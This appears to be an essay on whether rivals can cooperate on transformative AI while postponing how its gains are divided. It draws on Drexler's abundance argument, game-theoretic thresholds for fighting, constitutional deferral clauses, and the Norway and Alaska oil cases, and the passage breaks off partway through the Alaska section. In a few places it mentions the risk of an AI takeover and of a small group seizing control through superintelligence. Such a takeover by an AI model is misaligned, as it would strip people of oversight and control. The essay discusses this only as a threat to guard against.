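# Can deferring distribution questions sustain cooperation on transformative AI?

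## What deferring distribution means and who proposes it

Deferring distribution means cooperating on a joint project now and leaving open how to divide what it yields. For AI, the idea is that governments, companies or political camps that distrust one another should work together to make advanced AI safe and productive, and decide later who gets what.

In a modest example from September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to create a channel between their governments for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A channel for incidents is easy to agree on because it does not require the two countries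 to decide whose firms will sell the technology or which government will tax the profits.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes the same bargain at a far larger scale. In its "Plan A" scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and to delay its arrival until 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, describes it as essentially an arms control deal in which both countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each can take the time to become confident in its own systems without fearing that the other will cut corners.

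Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A windfall is a large, rapid gain in income that far exceeds the cost of producing it, such as the income from oil that is produced at ten dollars a barrel and sold at eighty. Cooperation means that rivals each accept a sacrifice or limit that is worthwhile only if the others accept theirs, for instance by slowing down, admitting inspectors to a data centre or publishing safety findings. Benefit sharing is the deliberate transfer of AI's gains, as money, access or resources, to people or countries that do not own the AI. If AI makes medicines cheaper everywhere, people who own no part of it benefit, but this is not benefit sharing because nobody chose to transfer the gains to them.

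### Four arrangements that look alike

People who speak of "settling distribution later" may have quite different arrangements in mind.

One form of deferral is to say nothing about who gets what share. The White House accord that the heads of large AI companies joined on September 29, 2026 seems to be an example. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists its terms as internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, all of which concern safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

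Some AI leaders go slightly further and make a vague promise. Altman and Pachocki (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Built for broad benefit*, say everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", but they name no amount, payer or date. They are more specific about cooperation, proposing an international organisation that could, among other things, slow the development of the most advanced systems when safety work needs time to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is even vaguer, writing in *The Future is for Everyone* that the coming abundance "can be shared by everyone".

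Altman states the sequence most clearly in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, meaning getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to become richer so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before. On this view, waiting avoids a quarrel over distribution and also gives growth time to make a generous settlement politically possible.

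An early rule differs from deferral, though the two can look alike. The parties agree on a binding rule of division before the gains arrive, even if no one is paid for years. *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), describes one such rule, the windfall clause, under which AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away a considerable part of their profits if those profits ever become large enough to shake the world economy. Plan A also has an early rule. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments in the scenario auction permits for scarce automation capacity and spend the proceeds on a dividend for citizens.

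Finally, parties can make an interim deal with a set date for renegotiation. Two companies might share safety test results for two years on provisional terms and commit to renegotiating those terms on a named day. The date keeps the parties from putting off the question indefinitely, but it does little unless they also know who will decide and how. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's central agreement contains no actual decision procedures.

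Parties fully defer distribution only if they say nothing about it or make just a vague promise. This distinction matters when using historical cases as evidence. If an oil state fixed its distribution formula before it sold any oil, its success is evidence about setting rules early and doesn't support leaving the question open, even if its citizens then waited a long time for their share.

### The case for enlarging the total

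The belief that growth should come before division is much older than AI. Ministers in Brazil's military government talked of growing the cake first. In January 2026 Lisa Nandy, the British culture secretary, spoke of the need for "a bigger pie". Tax Research UK's *Pie theory* (2026) attacked that phrase as a promise of growth first and redistribution later, "if we're lucky". Among people who think about AI, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers the most careful defence of enlarging the total.

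Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, considers altruists who want to change society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals or about God. Christiano doubts that this is a reasonable goal, mainly because it would not be particularly desirable even if it worked. People with different values can each use their resources to increase the total or their own share of it, and all of them would much prefer everyone to work on increasing the total.

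The prisoner's dilemma shows why that preference alone does not give any single person a reason to cooperate. In it, each of two people can take a gain *g* by imposing a loss *c* on the other, where *c* is larger than *g*. Taking leaves a person better off by *g* whatever the other does, but if both take, each ends up worse off by *c* − *g* than if neither had. To get around this, Christiano uses a thought experiment in which the other person is a perfect copy of you, who came into existence a few seconds ago and has lived independently since. Such a recent copy will presumably choose whatever you choose, so deciding to take amounts to deciding that both of you take. Christiano does not say how many seconds must pass before this reasoning stops working, but he reports that such cases have led him to cooperate often "without a realistic hope of reciprocation", and he thinks the reasoning may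 apply even more strongly to groups.

A second strand of the argument matters more for bargains over AI. Christiano asks what a person would want from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society they will occupy. From there, a larger total is good news, since some of the gain should on average reach them. Christiano concedes in passing that this holds even if we can tell afterwards that the gain did not reach them. A person reasoning about what to value can perhaps accept that, but a government or a trade union that agreed to wait will judge its leaders by the outcome.

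*Considerations for growing the pie* (2026), a forum post by Zach Stein-Perlman, revived the argument after a conversation in which friends compared the two kinds of effort and at first overlooked most of the reasons against working for one's own share. The post quotes Christiano at length, including two further points, that a project most people regard as good gets more help and less resistance, and that other people's considered values deserve some weight in their own right. Stein-Perlman adds that if careful reflection leads many people to similar values, it matters less which faction holds the most resources and more that humanity avoids a takeover by AI and reflects well. Stein-Perlman also argues that you might be wrong, and that giving power to yourself or your friends is better thought of as giving it to well-meaning peers who will go on disagreeing about important things than as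 giving it to "the champions of truth and goodness". More speculatively, Stein-Perlman extends the copy argument to beings in other universes whose choices correlate with ours, and does not know how strong this extension is but thinks it might be very strong.

The post accepts that it may be right to put some resources toward one's own share. It recommends at least responding to others in kind, and it counts preventing a takeover by humans as a way to increase the total. It says that none of its points is new.

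The argument supports working to increase the total, but it doesn't show that the parties should defer writing a rule for dividing it. If anything, it supports writing the rule, because parties bound by one have less to gain from struggling over shares and more reason to put their effort into the total. (The researcher Eric Drexler argues separately that the gain is so large that fighting over shares loses its point.) The argument also addresses individuals deciding how to spend their effort, and two governments that can inspect each other and sign treaties have options that a lone altruist lacks.

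Tobias Baumann, who writes on how to reduce future suffering, disputes the premise that working for one's own values is a zero-sum contest. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann argues that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, and that even in a real prisoner's dilemma it can be rational to defect, although repeated play makes cooperation a plausible strategy. Baumann also notes that groups with conflicting values ordinarily pursue their own priorities first and strike an explicit compromise later, for example in a parliament. Baumann concedes that this is not optimal in theory but considers it fairly robust. It is also a form of deferral, but unlike most AI proposals, it relies on an institution that exists before the dispute and that no party can easily shut down.

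In another post on *Rational Altruist*, Christiano observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the present, but sees a good chance that AI will end this pattern. Who holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may matter for a very long time. If so, distribution questions can't be deferred indefinitely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider which challenges people can leave to a well-aligned superintelligence, and they set apart those that arise early and those where the window of opportunity closes early. The division of AI's gains could well belong to the second group.

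### Who ends up with the gains

One commenter on the 2026 post replied that the greatest winners in real life work to get as large a part as possible while persuading everyone around them that the virtuous thing is to enlarge the whole. The commenter's example was Sam Altman, accused of recruiting skilled people to build an "open" AI for all humanity and then making the company closed and profit-oriented. The commenter added that the scheme needs enthusiasm for growth because too few people would join without it, and that it often ends predictably, typically with someone just saying "I don't need you anymore" once the work is complete.

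This is one person's impression of how people reach the top, and a few remembered cases cannot establish the commenter's belief that it is closer to a rule than an exception. But the comment describes a specific mechanism, a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will be able, and tempted, to break it later. The commenter recommends two ways to set rules early. A free software licence prevents a project's leader from shutting out the volunteers who wrote the code, and a cooperative prevents a boss from dismissing the early employees and keeping the long-term value. The commenter favours cooperation but objects to entering it on trust alone.

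Advanced AI could make it easier to abandon cooperation, because a party with sole control of superintelligence would not need partners. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies align their systems, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that some of their options would amount to taking over the world.

Rivals may also be unable to keep distribution out of their negotiations. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that an agreement to slow down already settles who keeps the technological lead and who gets access to the best research. Even a deal that doesn't mention money would therefore divide up the advantages that later earn it. Plan A would attract Beijing because it gives Chinese firms time to catch up, but this is also what Washington would be most likely to refuse.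 Better inspection does not help if one side finds the division itself unacceptable.

### How to tell whether deferral worked

Past cases offer a way to test these arguments. The questions for each case are whether cooperation lasted once the money came, whether the postponed division took place, and whether those who had waited accepted it.

The timing in the opening question matters because a promise to cooperate is easy to make while there is nothing to seize. The division counts as having happened only if money or assets have changed hands; a law or a speech is not enough. Acceptance is the hardest to observe. Revolt, secession and repeated attempts to overturn the settlement are signs that people have not accepted it, but quiet under a police state is weak evidence that they have. The answers can also differ within a single case. A government may hold its coalition together for decades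 without paying anyone, or a fair division may arrive only after a war. A deferral that failed might also have failed with a rule in place, so cases where the parties fixed a rule early are needed for comparison.

Oil is a useful case because its revenue is a windfall in the strict sense and goes first to whoever controls the wells or the treasury. Governments have also often said in advance how they would use the money, so their plans can be compared with what they did. Agricultural modernization is useful because it shows what happens to people who work in a growing industry while others own the land. Its gains spread through harvests, food prices, wages and rents.

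AI differs from both cases in at least two ways. One is that it can replace labour across the whole economy. Farm workers who felt cheated could refuse to work at harvest time, and citizens of oil states mostly had other jobs that employers needed them to do. The Yicai commentary notes that labour's share of income has fallen in most countries since the early 1980s, and predicts that AI will make it fall faster. Plan A is meant to be the slow and careful path, yet *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the plan's scenario only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, while the economy roughly doubles every year. People without paid work may have little left to bargain with by the time distribution is negotiated.

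The other difference is that firms own AI from the start. In most oil-producing countries the state owns the oil in the ground, so a government that delays dividing the proceeds is delaying a decision about its own revenue. With AI, investors hold legal claims on the profits before any public decision. Deferring that decision leaves their claims in force, and anyone who later wants a different division has to take something from an owner. Farmland is a closer match here because it had owners long before the new seeds came. An oil state's failure to share money already in its treasury is therefore a bad sign for AI, and a success is less reassuring because the state had an easier task.

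## How a much larger total changes the gain from fighting over shares

Eric Drexler starts with a quarrel over a fixed stock of resources and asks how it changes as the stock grows. He presented the argument in a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again in a 2024 article with the same title. Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" more loosely, for a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

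Suppose two parties, A and B, each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. While the total is fixed, anything A gains B must lose. If the total grows by half, to 1.5, both can gain, since an even split gives each of them 0.75. But if A takes 90% of the new total, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, much less than B started with. Drexler puts normal world growth at about 3.5% a year. An economy growing at that rate takes about twelve years to grow by half, so this is roughly the situation politicians are used to.

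If the total instead grows 1000-fold, to 1,000, and A takes 90% of it, B still ends up with 100, which is 200 times B's original holding. An even split gives each of them 500.

To compare these outcomes, Drexler uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This is a form of diminishing marginal utility, because each further unit of wealth adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. With natural logarithms, raising a party's share from 50% to 90% adds about 0.59, whatever the size of the total. But a party that accepts an even split gains 0.41 when the total grows by half and 6.91 when it grows 1000-fold. The extra that A could get through greed is therefore larger than A's whole gain from peaceful growth in the first case, and about a twelfth of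 it in the second. Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk", and a party that tries to grab 90% of a 1000-fold total risks a gain of 6.91 to get another 0.59.

### When a fight is worth the risk

Drexler attaches no probabilities to this, but they are easy to add. Suppose each party can either accept half of the new total or fight for 90% of it, and that a party that loses the fight stays at 0.5, as if the growth had never reached it. Fighting pays if the chance of winning is higher than

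*p* = (utility of half − utility of losing) ÷ (utility of winning − utility of losing).

With logarithmic utility and a new total of *T*, this is ln(*T*) ÷ ln(1.8*T*). With linear utility, where each extra unit is worth the same, it is (0.5*T* − 0.5) ÷ (0.9*T* − 0.5).

| | Total grows by half | Total grows 1000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Holding after an even split | 0.75 | 500 |
| Holding after winning a fight | 1.35 | 900 |
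| Holding after losing a fight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of winning needed, logarithmic utility | 41% | 92% |
| Chance of winning needed, linear utility | 29% | 56% |

With logarithmic utility, a party that would gamble on slightly worse than even odds when growth is moderate should want to be almost certain of winning when growth is enormous. With linear utility, the required probability of winning also rises as the total grows, but it never exceeds about 56%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on diminishing marginal utility.

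It also depends on what the loser gets. If the loser ends up with a tenth of the new total instead of 0.5, the threshold with logarithmic utility is 73% whether the total grows by half or 1000-fold. The size of the total no longer matters because a fight only decides how the growth is divided and doesn't put it at risk. A larger total discourages fighting when the fight could destroy the gains or shut the loser out of them. This may well be true of a war between nuclear powers, and Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible consequence, but it is less obviously true of two companies suing each other over a patent.

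Drexler thinks the logarithmic scale understates how much a larger total reduces the gain from fighting over shares. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care much more about going to $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, even though the scale treats the two doublings as equal. This seems right for personal consumption, and it would raise the thresholds.

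In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning, because research advances in unexpected directions and governments don't know what their rivals have built or stolen. That would rule out being 92% sure. The article's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Drexler also warns that resolving the uncertainty about who is ahead could be dangerous, because a side that came to believe it was losing might turn to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

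The uncertainty helps less if utility is linear. Two rivals can't both have a 60% chance of winning, but both can easily believe they do, and with a threshold of 56% they would both fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, lists such overconfidence among the possible reasons opposing political groups so rarely agree to cancel their offsetting spending.

### States that want an advantage

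A government preparing for war cares how its resources compare with its rival's. A 90% share is nine times what the rival has, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. If the government values only its share, and would hold 90% if it won and 10% if it lost, it should fight whenever its chances of winning are better than even, however large the total is.

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether states care mainly about their own gains or about gains relative to others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that the answer depends on the constraints states face. Earlier work had mostly traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. If Powell is right, a richer world could make states worry less about relative gains, but only if something also made it hard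 for one state to use its new wealth against another.

Drexler largely agrees. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of the project, he writes that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". For security, Drexler proposes defensive stability, in which AI helps states build defences so strong that attacking is pointless, along with inspections that show each side what the other is deploying without revealing its secrets. He asserts in the 2024 article that this can work even when one side has far more resources, but leaves the details outside the article and says that the topic needs more investigation. For states, then, the argument from abundance depends on a second, much less developed argument about weapons.

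Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, gives a reason to worry about that second argument. In the model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also give them leverage in other disputes. A state that arms to deter an attack has to keep paying for its weapons, which makes peace worse for it and attacking relatively more attractive. The other state then has to arm more in response. The two can agree to limit their military competition, but only up to the point where one of them would prefer war. This cycle of arming can occur even when neither state is poor.

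An even split may also be the wrong offer. Powell (1996) relates the risk of war to the gap between the current division of benefits and the distribution of power. If a state already has about what it could expect to win by force, it would lose more by fighting than it would gain. Half is therefore a stable share for two equals, but a state that expects to win more than half by fighting will want more. Tomasik dislikes this conclusion but agrees that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". The distribution of power may also change. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to profoundly change what determines military strength, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

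### People who want rank or power

A positional good is one whose value depends on how its owner compares with others. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which not everyone can do however advanced technology becomes.

Drexler replies that growth makes inequality of rank easier to bear. The existing order can stay while poverty disappears. In the talk's version, the billionaires remain on top and build starships, while the poorest people in the world "only have orbital spacecraft". This might satisfy people who are afraid of losing their position, but it offers nothing to those who want a higher one. It also keeps the present ratios of wealth, whereas the two-party example splits the total evenly.

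Power over other people is harder to deal with, and Drexler calls the value that people place on it "problematic". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, are more hopeful, because they think most people's appetite for power also diminishes quickly as they get more of it. In their view, most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is plausible for most people, but the leaders of governments and large companies will be the ones bargaining over AI, and the people who rise to those positions are not a random sample.

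Some of what people want from a victory has nothing to do with wealth. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler admits in a footnote that estimates based on material welfare may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of recovering sacred national soil. A larger total mostly means more money to offer, but Tomasik adds that offering people money to give up something sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although they may give it up for something else they hold sacred.

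### Movements that can always use more

The assumption of diminishing marginal utility seems safest for an ordinary person's consumption, since nobody can eat a thousand dinners. But a person who wants to spread a religion, or to create as many happy beings as possible, may value the millionth unit of resources as much as the first. Tomasik describes a more extreme agent, who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Such an agent would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter in the reachable universe to a guarantee of half of it. In the calculation above, an agent with squared utility would gain from fighting over a 1000-fold total even if its chance of winning were only 31%. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

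Linear wants may be much more common, and *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) explains why growth could make them more prominent. People spend first on what they need most, and as they get richer, their spending moves to whatever they tire of most slowly. Someone with a million times today's wealth would therefore spend most of it on wants that barely diminish. These might be altruistic, but they could equally be wants for more years of bliss, more shrines to oneself, or bigger works of art than a rival has. So growth, which is supposed to make people relaxed about their share, could leave them mainly with wants for which the size of that share still matters.

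This counts against deferral. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who have some wants that are quickly satisfied and others that are linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. These people settle matters by Nash bargaining, a standard model that picks the division with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. If they bargain now, they might get most of what they want from the goods that satisfy them quickly. If they wait until they are very rich, only the linear wants are left, and those are harder to meet. On this account, the parties should settle the division early, while their wants are still modest.

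Movements can gain from a deal even without growth. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning total control, fighting is worth 50 out of 100 to each. A compromise that keeps the species the ecologists care about most and removes much of the suffering elsewhere might be worth 60 to both, because the two sides care most about different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would work nearly as well between groups with linear wants that each need resources used in one particular way, such as two groups that want to worship different gods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* is more optimistic about goals that many people share even slightly. It argues, much as Christiano does about copies, that each person who moves a dollar towards the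 shared goal can expect others to do the same.

### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler attaches two demanding conditions to the argument. One is that the parties understand the prospect of enormous growth in advance. In 2018 Drexler thought that serious policy discussion couldn't yet take such growth as a premise, and proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats prepare draft agreements for when reality gives, in the talk's words, "a hard shove". By 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Meta were promising abundance in public. That helps, but the condition requires much more than hearing a company's promise, because a government has to believe in the 1000-fold total strongly enough to give up an advantage it could have now.

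The other condition, which Drexler gives in a note to the 2024 article, is that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion rather than a series of small ones. It takes about seventeen successive increases of 50% to multiply a total by 1,000. If the parties treat each increase as a separate contest, starting from equal holdings, the threshold for fighting is 41% every time, far below 92%. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, where the economy roughly doubles each year, a 1,000-fold increase takes about ten years, and the threshold for each year's contest is about 54%.

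Parties that look ahead would do better than this, since by fighting this year they could lose the growth of every later year. Repeated dealings also let each side punish the other for cheating. Tomasik points to Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which strategies that cooperated first and answered defection with defection did well without outside enforcement. But the protection from repeated dealings weakens if one early victory could end the contest permanently.

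### Why a cheap division may still not happen

Even with Drexler's own figures, cooperation does not follow automatically. *Coercive Cooperation* gives two great powers 95 points each if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, each faces an uncertain result somewhere in between. Drexler says the two would cooperate if they had mutual confidence and made informed, rational choices. But a state that is sure its rival will cooperate can gain 5 points by betraying it, and a state that expects betrayal does better by arming, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation to defect. Defences that made domination impossible would remove the temptation, but the parties would first have to agree to build them. Drexler lists ignorance of the option, institutional inertia and distrust as obstacles.

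The larger total makes very unequal divisions easier to accept, not only fair ones. Suppose A offers B only a tenth of the 1000-fold total. With logarithmic utility, and with 0.5 again the result of losing, B should refuse and fight for half only if its chance of success is above 77%. A strong party that understands Drexler's argument might therefore use it to offer less.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, paying every person $40,000 a year would take only 5% of output. They write that for an extremely rich state, the most important thing is to give 0.1% of its income instead of nothing. But people who can easily afford to give don't always give much. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without depleting it, and that they give away about $50 billion,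 or 6% of that. They take this as weak evidence that vastly greater wealth would not greatly raise the proportion people give.

Putting off the division also creates a commitment problem. Suppose the growth arrives with A holding 900 and B holding 100. A would lose 0.59 on the logarithmic scale by handing over 400, which is little compared with the 7.5 it has gained since the start. But the growth has already happened, so A can refuse without putting it at risk, and Drexler's model includes no other reason for A to share.

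## Agreeing on rules before the winners are known: Norway, Alaska and Botswana

Once growth has arrived, the party that holds most of the gains has little reason to share them. An early rule deals with part of this problem, because the parties sign it before anyone knows who will come out ahead. *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (Kolstad, 2005) traces this idea to the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who called it the veil of uncertainty in their work on constitutions. People who can't tell whether a rule will favour them tend to accept one they could live with in any position. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in milk subsidies but might support a general rule against government interference in prices, because its effect on the farm is much harder to work out. People often don't know how a long-lasting rule will affect them, so they don't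 have to imagine this veil as they do the veil of ignorance.

Suppose two rivals hold 0.5 each and expect the total to grow from 1 to 1,000, with each equally likely to take the whole gain. If utility is the natural logarithm of a party's final holding, the winner's 999.5 gives a utility of 6.9 and the loser's 0.5 gives −0.7, so the gamble has an expected utility of about 3.1 for each party. An agreed equal split would give each party 500, for a utility of 6.2. A guaranteed holding of about 22 would be as good as the gamble, so each party should be willing to sign almost any rule that promises it more than that.

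The parties can agree to an equal split even if they have some idea who will win. With these numbers, a party should prefer the equal split unless it is more than 91% sure of winning. With linear utility, the threshold falls to 50%, so any party that thinks it will probably win will refuse.

After the race, the winner prefers 6.9 to 6.2 and would rather reopen the deal. The veil makes the rule easy to sign, but the winner has no reason to keep it. This is the commitment problem again, and only a court, an electorate or some other force that the winner can't ignore will solve it.

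### Whether uncertainty helps people agree

Kolstad tests the idea in a model of two countries that can each pay to cut pollution harming both. At first, neither knows how much it would gain from each unit of pollution cut, and the model draws the two benefits at random between 0 and 1. Kolstad measures the difficulty of agreement by the payment one country would have to make to bring the other into the plan that is best for the two together. If their costs are equal and the benefits are still unknown, no payment is needed, because both expect to gain from the plan. Once they learn the benefits, one country would do better outside the plan if the other's benefit is more than about 1.4 times its own, which happens roughly 71% of the time. By this measure, agreement is easier before the countries learn their benefits.

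Kolstad rules out contracts whose terms depend on later outcomes because politics makes them unlikely. The windfall clause is such a contract, since a company would pay only if its profits became enormous. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) proposes a transfer scheme that reduces the harm done when countries learn who gains, and may even make that knowledge helpful.

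Other work that Kolstad reviews points the opposite way. Cooper studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while they face costs and are unsure of the benefits. This may be a different kind of uncertainty. A government that doubts a project is worthwhile at all has a reason to stay out, but one that expects it to be worthwhile and doubts only who will gain most has a reason to settle the shares. Governments have both doubts about AI, and one that does not believe in a thousandfold gain will not give up much to secure half of it.

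In *The politics of international regime formation*, Oran Young asks why states agree on common rules for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. The veil of uncertainty is an important part of the answer. Because international rules are hard to change, governments can't foresee how a rule will affect their interests over its whole life, which gives them reason to look for terms that every party could accept.

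*Magna Carta Club*, a blog post about a lecture on constitutions, disputes that real constitution-makers are in this position, arguing that most constitutional rules permanently lock in advantages that somebody already has. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, describe a bargain from 1787 that fits this view. Southern delegates accepted broad federal powers over commerce in return for a twenty-year ban on federal interference with the slave trade. They knew whom the ban favoured. The enslaved people had no part in the negotiation, and a veil of uncertainty protects only the people negotiating.

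But the same delegates misjudged the future. Some historians think they expected settlers to move south-west, which would have given the South control of the government by the time the ban expired. The settlers went north-west instead. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when it pushed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It then won the presidency in 2000 and had to govern under those limits. Negotiators often underestimate how uncertain the future is, and that uncertainty helps them agree only if they recognise it.

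### The case for waiting

Uncertainty can also be a reason to put off deciding the details. Ginsburg and Dixon study "by law" clauses, which name a subject in the constitution and leave the details to a later legislature. Across 120 topics in 981 constitutions, they found at least one such clause in 59% of the constitutions. The average number per constitution rose from about 1.6 before 1919 to 3.5 after the Second World War.

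They explain these clauses by two kinds of cost. One is decision costs, the time and quarrelling that an agreement takes. In 1891, for example, delegates from the small and large Australian colonies settled their hardest question, whether the federal Senate would control money bills. Most delegates then preferred not to risk the federation over tariffs and the division of surplus revenue, so they left much of both to future legislators and set temporary rules for the meantime. Kenya's drafters, by contrast, put rules on abortion in the 2010 constitution. Those rules became the biggest topic of public debate, and many observers feared that the whole constitution would fail, although 67% of voters eventually approved it.

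Drafters may decide wrongly if they settle a question before the facts are known. South Africa's 1996 constitution requires the state to help citizens gain access to land "on an equitable basis" but leaves the method to parliament. The drafters worried that a badly designed programme would damage food supplies and exports. The government later shifted its grants from poor individual landholders towards larger groups and black farming businesses. The drafters wanted this flexibility, but many supporters of land reform have criticised the change.

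Constitutions with more of these clauses also tend to last longer. Each extra clause is associated with a roughly 5% lower risk that a country will replace its constitution, after controlling for wealth, democracy, ethnic divisions and other factors. I would not rely heavily on this correlation, because countries that trust their legislatures may both defer more decisions and keep their constitutions longer.

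The drafters also tended to set limits on the decisions they deferred. Of 81 clauses about who may vote, 58 required the legislature to act and 64 restricted what it could decide. A fixed review date was less reliable. Iraq's constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, but the committee took nearly a year to form, and its proposals were still stalled in parliament when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. In all these cases the drafters could leave the question to a legislature, but two governments that put off dividing the gains from AI have no common parliament to decide it.

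Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives another reason why early rules may be hard to write. In the model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes enforcement easier, as most political scientists had argued, because each state can punish the other for cheating, but it also makes the bargaining harder. If a deal will bind for decades, holding out for slightly better terms is worth a long delay.

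Trade negotiations fit the model well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only on the eve of the date when the American negotiators' authority ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Standoffs are less likely when each day without a deal does the parties a lot of harm compared with the value of what they are fighting over. Fearon also expects states to sign vague agreements when they think nothing firmer could be enforced, which could explain vague promises about AI.

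Young argues that lasting rules are easier to agree on, while Fearon argues that they are harder. They can both be right if the difficulty depends on whether the parties can already see who gains. A permanent rule giving 60% of AI profits to the United States would set off the fight that Fearon describes. A permanent rule that any company earning above some enormous sum must pay a tenth of it into a common fund has a much less obvious loser. This suggests settling general claims early and the amounts later, which is roughly what resource-rich Norway, Alaska and Botswana did.

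### Norway

In 1958 the Geological Survey of Norway told the government it could discount the chance of finding oil off the Norwegian coast. A huge gas discovery in the Netherlands the next year made companies more hopeful, and in 1962 the American firm Phillips Petroleum asked for permission to explore. Norway claimed sovereignty over its continental shelf in May 1963, and a law passed that June made the state the owner of whatever lay under the seabed.

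In March 1965, Norway and Britain agreed to divide the North Sea along a line halfway between their coasts, with very little idea where the oil was. Britain could have argued that a deep trench near the Norwegian coast marked the end of Norway's shelf, but it did not pursue that argument. When Phillips found the giant Ekofisk field in 1969, not far from the line on the Norwegian side, Britain kept to the treaty.

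The treaty also had a deferral clause, which said that if a deposit turned out to cross the line, the two governments would seek agreement on how to exploit it and divide the proceeds. The Frigg gas field did cross it, and in 1976 they agreed to assign about 61% to Norway and 39% to Britain. This is one of the better examples of deferral working between states, but the conditions were favorable. The two countries were allies, neither could exploit the field in an orderly way without the other, and Britain had by then found plenty of oil of its own.

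The terms for companies came later and kept changing. Norway founded a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972. In 1975, after oil prices had roughly quadrupled, it added a special tax on oil profits that also applied to fields already in production. The combined tax rate on those profits is now 78%. The companies complained but stayed, because the oil could only be extracted in Norway.

Norway took the longest to decide how to spend the money. Its governments borrowed in the 1970s in expectation of oil income, and parliament didn't pass a law creating a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, until 1990. The budget had no surplus to save for several more years, so the first deposit came in 1996. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, governments can spend about as much as the fund is expected to earn after inflation, which they estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. According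 to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the fund holds roughly $2 trillion, and disputes continue over which companies it should exclude and how it should use its votes as a shareholder. Norwegians hardly argue, though, about whether the money belongs to the public.

### Alaska

Alaska also had a public claim before it had much oil. The law that made it a state in 1959 let it choose about 100 million acres of federal land and required it to keep the mineral rights. It had already selected land around Prudhoe Bay when companies discovered the oil field there in 1968.

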